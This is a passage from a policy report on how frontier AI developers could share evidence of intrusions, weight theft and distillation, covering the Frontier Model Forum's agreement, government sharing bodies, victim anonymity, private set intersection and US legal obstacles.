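| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | No |

The Forum defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". This clearly includes attempts to steal model weights. Suppose a member finds malware on a machine that stores its weights and learns the address of the server that controls it. The address is a cyber-threat indicator, so the member could send it to the other five companies. The member could also describe how the intruder moved through its network, since the category includes methods of attack.

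The other members could then search for the intruder. The agreement permits nine uses of shared information, and three fit this purpose: improving threat detection, building systems that detect unauthorised access, and finding security gaps in a company's own systems. The rest include safety research, testing models and preparing incident response plans. All nine must serve safety or security.

That restriction should somewhat reassure a victim that fears losing customers, which is the risk in Gal-Or and Ghose's model. A member that used news of a breach to win a rival's customers would break the agreement. But the published terms mention no penalty, and a victim might find it hard to prove where a rival's salespeople heard about the breach.

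The Forum restricts sharing to its members, but a member may rely on an outside security firm to monitor part of its network. The Forum has not published anything like the Traffic Light Protocol's labels to show whether members may pass an indicator to such a firm. If members may not do so, they can search only the records that their own staff can reach.

### What the agreement leaves to its members

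The published terms allow members to take the steps needed to link breaches at different companies, but don't require them to. A member that finds an intruder doesn't have to report it, one that receives an indicator doesn't have to search for it, and one that finds a match doesn't have to tell the company that supplied the indicator. FS-ISAC is voluntary too, but its staff compare each new report with earlier ones. The Forum has described its exchange as secure and confidential, without mentioning anyone who compares reports.

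In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a public authority of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum preferred voluntary sharing, arguing that companies would limit what they shared if taking part in a sharing forum could trigger a duty to report. Two days later, at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting."

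The argument is plausible, given how tightly HPE's lawyers restricted sharing during Cloud Hopper. But the distinction between information sharing and reporting could leave other developers uninformed. The Forum describes information sharing as something companies do in anticipation of future risks, and reporting as what follows a particular event. Discovering a break-in is a particular event, so a company that followed the scheme closely could report the break-in to a regulator and never tell the developer the intruder attacked next.

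According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI companies agree to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send the authorities updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Other developers would benefit only if the authorities shared some of this information with them.

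The brief also covers incident response, the work of containing an attack and recovering from it. The Forum expects the victim's own staff to lead, perhaps with help from lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies. The brief does not list other developers among these helpers, although they may be the only ones who can check whether the intruder has also attacked another developer.

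Voluntary sharing may be most useful for small clues. The Forum recommends it for near misses, false alarms and other worrying signs too minor for a formal report. Comparing such clues might have exposed the Orion backdoor months earlier.

Yet the Forum also wants members to share only information that others can act on. Meserole advised Congress to prioritize useful signals over volume, and the brief warns against burdening recipients with reports that lack context or clear relevance. This advice can save analysts' time, but it might also lead a member with a tentative suspicion, like Volexity's about Orion, to decide it isn't yet worth sharing.

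### What members have shared so far

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the exchange to develop advice and test datasets for handling dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack. In May it said the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

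These statements partly answer a criticism from 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how members were implementing and using the agreement. Members had evidently begun to use it by February. But the Forum has not reported how many items they shared, which companies supplied them, or whether any included indicators from a real intrusion. As with the government's Automated Indicator Sharing, even a large total would not show whether anyone had discovered a breach.

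The public record does not show why no such discovery has been disclosed. The members may not have found any intruders worth reporting, or may have found some and kept quiet. One member may have shared an indicator that matched nothing at the others. The exchange may also have already exposed a breach that the companies involved have kept confidential, as the agreement allows.

Jailbreaks are much easier to share than evidence of a break-in. A company that receives a new jailbreak can test it on its own model within minutes, and the company that shares it faces little embarrassment, because researchers regularly find new jailbreaks in every developer's models. To use an indicator from a break-in, a company needs logs from the right machines and months, and finding no match is only weak evidence that it wasn't breached. The company that shares the indicator also reveals to its rivals that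 someone got past its defences. Success in sharing jailbreaks therefore shows that the channel works and that rivals are willing to use it, but gives little reason to expect that they would use it after a serious breach.

### Joint action against distillation

The closest known example of cross-victim correlation among frontier developers concerns distillation. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a longer version of the Bloomberg story, adds that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

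The three had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because they worried that Chinese companies were using their models' answers to build cheaper imitations and take their customers. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation was costing American developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

The companies have not explained what they exchange, but such sharing could expose a copier at more than one developer. For example, developer A might notice several hundred new accounts asking long series of similar programming questions, day and night, using the same few internet addresses and payment details. A closes the accounts and sends those details to developer B. B searches its customer records and finds that a group of accounts it had taken for ordinary customers uses the same addresses and belongs to the same copier.

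An intruder who steals model weights is harder to detect than a copier who trains a model on answers from the developer's own service. The developer has a record of each request the copier makes and the account that sent it, much as the provider's logs covered almost every victim in the attacks on shared cloud services. An intruder may leave traces on only a few internal machines and can try to delete them. A copier also needs a great many answers to train a model, so the activity becomes easier to notice the longer it continues, while an intruder needs to copy the weights only once.

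Stopping a copier is also simpler than removing an intruder. The developer can close the copier's accounts and block new ones with the same details, but a company that finds an intruder must work out which machines and passwords the intruder controls before it can be confident that it has cut off all the intruder's access.

Developers also have much less to lose by admitting that someone has distilled their models. The copier used a service open to paying customers, so the developer can complain without having to say that anyone broke into its network. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, for example, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies. On 30 September, it accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

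OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot shows that distillation was still a concern nearly six months after the cooperation became public. This doesn't mean the cooperation failed, since companies that compare their records may detect more distillation. It is unknown whether evidence from Google or Anthropic contributed to the accusation.

Copiers have found ways to avoid leaving such evidence. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, distinguishes direct attacks, which may be fairly simple to stop, from buying other people's conversations with a model. A copier who buys conversations needs no account with the developer. The users who had those conversations may have had ordinary reasons for them, so two developers that compared suspicious accounts could find nothing in common.

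The agreement doesn't clearly cover distillation either. None of the three categories names it, though "unauthorized access" could include someone who obtains answers in breach of the terms of service. Members may use shared information only for safety and security, and much of the harm from distillation is lost revenue. Meserole told Congress that distillation is also a security problem because a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse it once its developer releases it openly. He asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, which he said would be especially valuable for distillation.

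### A government center for AI threats

The US government has also tried to exchange threat information with AI companies. In January 2025 CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The JCDC is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies. The playbook invites AI companies to report attacks and weaknesses voluntarily, and provides checklists of what to include. A developer that followed it after a break-in would give CISA evidence to compare with reports from other victims. Unlike the Forum, CISA can also draw on what it sees in federal networks.

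The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, went further and called for an AI-ISAC. It gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security (CISA's parent department), along with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It would probably help AI companies compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about new kinds of phishing, malware or weaknesses in AI models.

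In February 2026 the center was still being planned. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo with several options was circulating among the agencies and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. He also hoped to design the center well enough that companies would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". The Forum's members had already been sharing information for almost a year, so the AI industry arguably had such a group already.

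Some existing sharing bodies doubt that the center is needed. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. IT-ISAC already has forums for discussing AI threats, and it exchanges information with other industries' centers through a national council. The government can already share any intelligence it has about AI threats through these channels. Meserole also urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, which he thought would be faster and more effective than building new institutions.

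Both organisations run channels that might lose members or influence to a new center, but their argument has some merit. If developers divided their reports between the Forum, IT-ISAC and an AI-ISAC, two matching clues could easily go to different groups, as happened with the early Orion sightings.

But IT-ISAC mostly discusses attackers who use AI, and says little about those who break into AI companies. A bank and a hospital can learn about AI-written phishing emails from their own industries' ISACs. A frontier developer looking for the spies who broke into another developer needs that developer's evidence, and the Forum can supply it only if both are members. An AI-ISAC could help if it admitted developers that don't belong to the Forum and gave them evidence from government investigations. The published plans do not show whether it would do either.

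### Other government efforts in 2026

Since February the administration has launched other bodies that work with AI companies. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group, announced in July, through which AI developers and providers of essential services can share information about software flaws that AI models have found. President Trump had ordered the Treasury and Defense departments, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office to set it up. The group is meant to coordinate repairs and keep companies from searching for the same flaws twice.

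Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for this work, had already begun to collect flaws from many industries and rank them by urgency. A developer that learned of a flaw this way might avoid a break-in by fixing it. To discover a past break-in, it would also need to know that intruders had used the flaw and what traces they had left.

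In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported no visible part in it for CISA, which had written the playbook for AI companies and whose parent department was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC. Four weeks later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was still missing, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

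On 12 November, the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reports could reveal how criminals use a developer's models, but they would be much less likely to reveal that someone had stolen one.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The proposal's definition of the sector explicitly includes model weights. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that designation can bring free help with incidents and threat intelligence tailored to the companies in a sector. A developer that had noticed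 nothing might then learn from the government that its network resembled another victim's, or that its data had turned up on a hacker's server.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expected the government to eventually treat at least frontier models as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. CISA's absence from the task force that autumn suggests he was right that choosing a lead agency would be difficult.

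## Whether a victim can stay anonymous among a handful of developers

A developer that finds an intruder might share the evidence more readily if its rivals could not tell who supplied it. FS-ISAC protects its members by leaving the victim's name out of its alerts. Removing the name would protect a victim much less in the Frontier Model Forum, which has only six members.

### Counting the candidates

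Suppose one of the six developers reports a break-in and an intermediary removes the developer's name from the report. Each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates, so a blind guess has a one in five chance of being right. If the report names the victim's cloud provider and only two of the five use that provider, the chance rises to one in two. If it also mentions a type of hardware that only one of those two has, the recipient knows who the victim is.

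FS-ISAC has over 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. A blind guess at which member was breached would be right about one time in 5,000. A detail that fits two in every five members still leaves 2,000 candidates, and a second such detail leaves 800. Singling out one firm would take about nine such details, each independent of the others.

However, a large membership protects a victim only if the report could describe many of the members. If only three banks use a certain program, a report about a flaw in that program has three possible sources. FS-ISAC also sends some alerts only to members in a particular region or community of interest, and readers may reasonably assume that one of those members is the source.

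Developers could also narrow the list by talking to one another. A wrongly suspected developer has good reason to deny the breach, and each believable denial removes a candidate. After four denials, the only company left is the victim, unless it has also falsely denied the breach.

### Details that help a search and identify the source

Huff and Li, computer scientists at the University of Arkansas, point out that an organisation that shares or requests information about an attacker risks being taken for one of the attacker's victims. A developer that asked its five rivals whether they had seen a certain control server would probably make them suspect that it had been breached.

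The address of an intruder's server usually reveals little about the victim, with exceptions such as the SolarWinds lookups, which contained the names of victims' networks. But an intruder who uses a separate server for each victim leaves no common address. Other developers would then need to know which supplier the intruder came through, which machines were affected and how the intruder reached the model weights, and these details narrow the list of possible victims. Removing the victim's name therefore protects anonymity best for simple indicators such as addresses, which are the least likely to connect two victims of a careful spy.

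Suppose an intruder copies a developer's model weights to a poorly guarded machine using the developer's internal program for scheduling training jobs. The program's name would identify the developer to anyone who had worked there. An editor could replace the name with "a job scheduler", and other developers could still check their own schedulers for unusual copying. They would not have the exact commands and file names, which might have made the search much quicker for any developer using the same software.

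Cloud providers are harder to disguise. Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell cloud computing. A developer that rents machines from one of them may need to name the provider so that others know which logs to search, but naming it may leave only one or two possible victims.

### Trusted intermediaries

Besides editing the report, an intermediary that knows the victim's identity can ask the victim for missing details, compare the evidence with other reports, and put two victims in touch if both agree. CERES, FS-ISAC's forum for central banks, hides the sender even from its staff, so they cannot introduce victims to each other.

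Victims are more likely to trust an intermediary that has no power to punish them. In the United States, for example, pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) explains that the aviation regulator handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

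A similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. So a neutral intermediary isn't enough to make companies take part. Aviation is also an imperfect comparison because ASRS mainly protects individuals, who are hard to identify among the many people who work in aviation, whereas a developer would be trying to hide a serious breach from five well-informed competitors. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, partly because competition may discourage developers from sharing information voluntarily.

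European financial institutions have separated threat sharing from bank supervision in another way. The ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* describes a community whose central platform comes from Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Centre, which is not a member. Central banks may join, but they must keep their security teams separate from the staff who supervise other banks. AI developers could use a similar arrangement to keep reports away from sales staff and government regulators, but it would not stop other developers' security teams from guessing the source.

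### Delay, larger pools and government advisories

An intermediary could delay passing on a report to make it harder for recipients to connect it with a recent outage or sudden password reset at one developer. The delay would make guessing harder but leave the same five candidates. The British government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* warns that information may be inaccurate if shared too soon and may lose its value if shared too late.

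If a victim delays sharing evidence, other developers may also delete the logs they need to search. Suppose an intruder is in developer B's network from 1 to 21 March, and developer A discovers its own breach on 1 April. If B keeps logs for 90 days and A shares the evidence at once, B can search the whole period. If A waits 90 days, B's logs will go back only to 1 April and will no longer cover the intrusion. The intermediary could prevent this by immediately asking all six developers to preserve their logs, without explaining why. The developers would learn that something had happened, but almost nothing about which of them had been breached.

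Mixing developers' reports with those of banks, cloud companies and universities would give each report more possible sources. This could work well for concealing the victim of an attack on ordinary office software. But if a report mentions model weights or a large cluster of AI chips, readers can rule out the banks. *Using Trust and Anonymity to Expand the Use of Anonymizing Systems* notes that systems that conceal who supplied security information become more useful as more organisations join, but that few organisations have adopted them.

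A developer could instead give its evidence to the government for use in a joint advisory. Readers might be unable to tell whether an indicator came from a company, an intelligence service or a hacker's server. This would hide the source better than a report sent only to members of the Frontier Model Forum, provided the advisory did not describe the victim as an AI developer. But the government would know who the victim was, which raises the Forum's worry about triggering a duty to report. An advisory may also come late. The one on Salt Typhoon appeared more than a year after the investigation began.

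### Comparing lists without showing them

A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets two parties compare evidence without handing it over. They find the entries their lists share while keeping the other entries secret. In an example from NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*, Alice has the letters of "private" and Bob has s, e, c, r and t. Alice learns that they share r, t and e, but not that Bob also has s and c.

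OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* describes one method. Suppose developer A's investigation found the addresses of three control servers, and developer B has a list of three addresses its computers contacted. A public rule turns each address into a number. A chooses 3 as its secret key and B chooses 5. Each raises its numbers to the power of its key, divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. They exchange the results, and each repeats the calculation with its own key on the numbers it received.

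| Developer | Address | Starting number | After its own key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Server 1 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| A | Server 2 | 11 | 15 | **43** |
| A | Server 3 | 19 | 44 | 39 |
| B | Server 2 | 11 | 29 | **43** |
| B | Server 4 | 13 | 40 | 33 |
| B | Server 5 | 23 | 22 | 26 |

Server 2 becomes 43 on both lists because the order in which the keys are applied doesn't matter, as (11³)⁵ and (11⁵)³ both equal 11¹⁵. B sends A's numbers back in their original order, so A can see that its second address produced the match. If B shuffled them first, A would learn only that the lists had one address in common. With numbers this small, either side could find the other's key by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger numbers or a related method based on elliptic curves.

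B had no reason to suspect server 2 and may not have known that it had itself been breached. The method therefore works as a retrospective search in which A keeps its other indicators private and B does the same with the rest of its logs. *PSI based on ECDH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that can give the result to only one party. If only A learned of the match, A would still have to warn B.

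The method hides the lists, but B still knows that A asked for the comparison, and each learns the length of the other's list. A request to check three addresses might by itself suggest that A has found an intruder. Developers could avoid this by comparing lists every week, whether or not anyone had found anything, and padding the lists to a standard length with random entries.

A group can also use an intermediary that sees neither the lists nor the matching addresses. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes such a system, designed for Canadian universities and research institutions that currently send their network logs to a central body in readable form. In one version, members use a secret key to disguise every address before sending it to the intermediary. The intermediary can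 detect a match only if enough members have submitted the same address. It learns which members have the match, and those members learn which of their addresses matched. In a test with real logs from 33 institutions, each with up to about 144,000 addresses, the calculation took 170 seconds.

If six developers used this system and required only two members for a match, both victims would learn that someone else had seen the same address, but not who. The intermediary could then ask each whether it wanted to meet the other. Computing time would probably not be a problem, since six companies form only 15 pairs. But two developers' complete logs would also share thousands of harmless addresses, such as those of video-call services. They would have to remove these first or submit only addresses they already considered suspicious. In the second case, a developer that had noticed nothing suspicious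 would not submit any addresses, and the system would miss its breach.

A dishonest developer could also add a publicly known control server that never appeared in its logs to its list, to find out whether a rival had contacted it. Rosulek and Trieu's *Compact and Malicious Private Set Intersection for Small Sets* presents a fast method for lists of up to 500 entries that remains secure when a party breaks the rules of the calculation. But Arpaci and colleagues note that even methods with this protection cannot stop someone from submitting invented entries. NIST describes a variant in which a party can prove that it is using the same list as before. This would make it harder to try new guesses each time, but it would not show that the first list was honest.

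For more than a decade, researchers have considered using private set intersection for security cooperation. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) used it in experiments and also described a version that reveals only how similar two lists are. A's and B's lists contain five different addresses between them and share one, so their similarity would be 0.2. All these versions match only identical entries, so they cannot compare tradecraft.

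### Whether a small group needs anonymity

Six companies that know one another may be more willing to speak openly than thousands that don't. *Wall Street's Biggest Banks Are Banding Together Against Cybercrime* (Shen, 2016) reported that eight of the largest American banks were forming their own group within FS-ISAC because hackers were more likely to target them. FS-ISAC already offered them anonymity, but its chief executive expected the smaller group to bring "more intensive and more rapid information sharing". The banks were competitors, as AI developers are. The group lasted long enough to expand into the energy sector (FS-ISAC, *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency*), but that doesn't show whether its members told one another about breaches.

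Security specialists often say they prefer to share sensitive information in small groups. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found that members of FIRST seldom used its large mailing lists for such information, partly because they could not be sure who would read it. They built most of their trust in small and medium-sized meetings. In interviews for EDUCAUSE Review's *How Can We Trust?*, specialists consistently said that the best information circulated in small, vetted groups whose members all knew one another. A practitioner quoted in CTSC's *Incident Response Communications* had colleagues who shared only with specific people at very few companies.

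The manual for Trident, software for running such groups, mentions that at least two specialists think trust begins to decline at about 100 members. This is a rough impression, and the group for which Trident was first developed has many times that number, but a group of six is well below 100. NCSC-NL's *Exploration of best practices for cybersecurity information sharing* adds that groups benefit from stable membership and need time to develop trust.

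Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own habits, and the trust they describe is between individuals. A security chief may be willing to phone a friend at a rival developer, but company lawyers can forbid the call, as HPE's did during Cloud Hopper. Formal rules don't necessarily lead members to share everything either. Security companies exchange threat information through the Cyber Threat Alliance under agreed business rules, yet Jenkins acknowledges that members still hold some of it back and that the alliance discourages them from sharing details about victims. But those victims are usually the members' customers, while a frontier developer would be deciding whether to reveal its own breach.

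A victim could give its evidence to one named person at each of the other five developers, who would be allowed to share it only with the staff who search the logs. These people would know who the victim was, but the evidence could then include the cloud provider, the hardware and the exact commands, and recipients could call with questions. The press, investors and most of its rivals' employees need not find out.

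Expanding the Forum would improve coverage more than anonymity. With ten members instead of six, a member guessing at random which of the others was the victim would still be right one time in nine, and the new members would need time to earn the others' trust.

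## Legal and commercial reasons for a developer to stay silent

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and its board that April, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from Metz's article in July 2024.

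OpenAI's reasoning, as Metz described it, did not account for other developers. The same hacker might have tried to break into Anthropic's or Google's systems, and by July 2024 even a company that kept its logs for a year would have deleted those from early 2023. Evidence from another developer might also have helped OpenAI check its belief that the hacker was a lone individual.

The Frontier Model Forum did not yet exist when OpenAI made this decision, but a federal law already protected companies that shared evidence of a break-in with one another. A lack of legal protection therefore cannot fully explain OpenAI's silence.

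### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency called CISA) lets a company give a cyber threat indicator to any other company or to the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This central permission is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. The company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Recipients must obey any lawful limits the sender sets on using or sharing the indicator, so a label such as TLP:AMBER can have some legal force.

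The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator as the law allows. To get this protection when sharing with the federal government, a company must also follow an approved procedure. Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to the shared information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). This exemption addresses one of the concerns GAO recorded in 2004, that a Freedom of Information Act request could expose a company's report.

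The law also protects legal privilege, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* After a breach, a company's lawyers often hire the investigators, partly so the company can keep the findings out of court. Without this protection, an opponent could argue that the company waived privilege by showing some of the findings to a rival.

All this covers only lawsuits about the sharing itself. If thieves copied a developer's model, investors or customers could still sue the developer for protecting it poorly. They would be more likely to hear of the theft if several other companies knew about it.

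The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* also leaves contracts binding. A developer that rents computers may have promised to keep details of the cloud provider's network confidential, and would then need the provider's consent to share them. The law does not require anyone to share an indicator, nor does it require a company that receives one to warn others or act on it.

### Whether evidence of stolen weights is covered

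The legal definition of an indicator is broader than the one security specialists use, covering intruders' methods as well as the traces they leave. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), it includes ways of defeating security controls, methods of controlling hacked machines, and the harm an incident caused, "including a description of the information exfiltrated". If a developer discovered that an intruder had copied its model weights to a rented server, it could share the server's address, how the intruder got past the login checks, and the fact that the stolen files were model weights.

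It covers only information that is "necessary to describe or identify" such things. Other developers might need to know which type of storage system the intruder copied the weights from, but they would not need to know how the victim trained the model or when it planned to release it. An employee who secretly copied weights to a portable drive would probably also count as a threat, because the copying happens on a computer system.

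Distillation fits the definition of a cybersecurity threat less well, because the definition excludes anything that "solely involves" breaking a consumer term of service or licence. This exclusion might cover someone who distils a model through an ordinary account and breaks only the ban on training other models, though using stolen access keys goes beyond breaking the terms. It is also unclear whether the terms that business customers accept are "consumer" terms.

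The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but he wanted Congress to add definitions for threats such as distillation attacks. An amendment is less urgent for stolen weights, since a spy who breaks into a network to copy files is the kind of threat Congress had in mind in 2015.

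### Two lapses and another deadline

The law was due to last ten years and expired at the end of September 2025. McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* reports that Congress revived it on 12 November, after a government shutdown. Inside Privacy reported that this extension ran out on 30 January 2026. President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. In September, a temporary funding bill moved the deadline from the end of that month to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

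On 5 December 2026 the law was therefore in force but due to expire in less than a week. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) noted that experts consulted by GAO wanted a long-term renewal. Thirty-five business groups wrote to congressional leaders in November to ask for one. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that only the House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension.

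Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants Congress to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, told Roll Call that Paul confuses the law with CISA, an agency whose past work on online disinformation Paul opposes.

Companies stay protected for anything they shared before an expiry. A developer that reported a control server to its rivals on 10 December would still be protected after the 11th. If it found the server on 12 December instead, and Congress had passed no extension, it would have to share without the protection or wait for Congress to act. Congress protected companies retroactively in February 2026, but their lawyers could not have counted on that during the gap.

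The law's lapse seems to have had little effect on companies that already share. The Congressional Research Service had warned that an expiry might make companies less willing to share and that the market for security services could collapse. Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Frontier developers belong to this group, since their agreement was only six months old when the law first lapsed.

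### Confidential meetings with officials

Companies also lost a protected setting for talking to the government. President Trump abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) within weeks of returning to office in 2025, Smart Cities Dive reported. CIPAC had let the FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies discuss attacks and weaknesses with companies that run water, power and telecommunications systems, according to CyberScoop. Its charter, published by CISA (2023), gave it no authority to set federal policy.

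The Department of Homeland Security set up a replacement about 15 months later, called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* criticises the department for leaving out the liability protections that companies had valued most in CIPAC. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly about their vulnerabilities.

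Health-ISAC may overstate what CIPAC offered. CIPAC's best-documented legal benefit was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and release their records. The exemption kept discussions private but did not give participants immunity from lawsuits. An executive would still hesitate to describe a theft of model weights in a meeting without knowing who could later obtain the minutes.

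The gap affects AI developers less directly than it affects hospitals or power companies. AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own, so developers would mostly have to take part through the information technology sector. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, raised a similar concern in June 2026, asking Congress to clarify when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to agencies.

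### Antitrust

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or dividing up a market, so lawyers worry when rivals meet in private. The 2015 law exempts companies when they exchange threat indicators or help one another prevent, investigate or limit an attack, but not when they exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

A developer could therefore tell its rivals how an intruder copied an unreleased model's weights. But if it added that the theft would delay the model's launch until March, it would be sharing a competitive plan. Security staff can usually leave such details out. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief mentions legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law.

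Even without the exemption, the antitrust risk looks modest. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, said in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that they did not think antitrust law should stand in the way of legitimate sharing. Technical evidence, such as the address of an attacking computer, is very different from prices or business plans, and companies can exchange it without weakening competition. But the statement does not bind the courts or prevent private parties from suing.

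A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 may have made developers more cautious. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

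The suit concerns an alleged agreement to hold back products. It does not challenge exchanging indicators or investigating break-ins, and a ruling against the companies would not make either illegal. The suit could still discourage security staff from calling a rival. Plaintiffs in such cases usually ask for the defendants' messages to one another, so a company's lawyer might prefer fewer messages on any subject.

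Some senators tried to go further than the 2015 law by adding an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A broad exemption might reassure developers that want to cooperate on safety in general, but sharing most evidence of a break-in requires only the existing exemption, renewed for long enough that companies can rely on it.

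### Export control

Meserole also asked for guidance on export control law, which restricts the transfer of certain technology to other countries. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. All six Forum members employ people from many countries and have staff abroad, so a report to a rival's security team may reach someone the rules cover.

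Sharing the address of a control server should not raise export-control problems. A fuller account might include a copy of the intruder's malware, or explain how the developer protects a large cluster of AI chips. Lawyers would have to check whether export controls cover any of this, which could take days while an intruder is still active in another developer's network. The phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" could be read as overriding those controls for genuine indicators, but a developer may not want to be the first to test that reading.

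### When a developer must report stolen weights

Some laws limit a developer's freedom to stay silent. They differ in which thefts the developer must report and who learns of them.

| Rule | When it covers stolen weights | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | When the theft results in death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency officials; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police |
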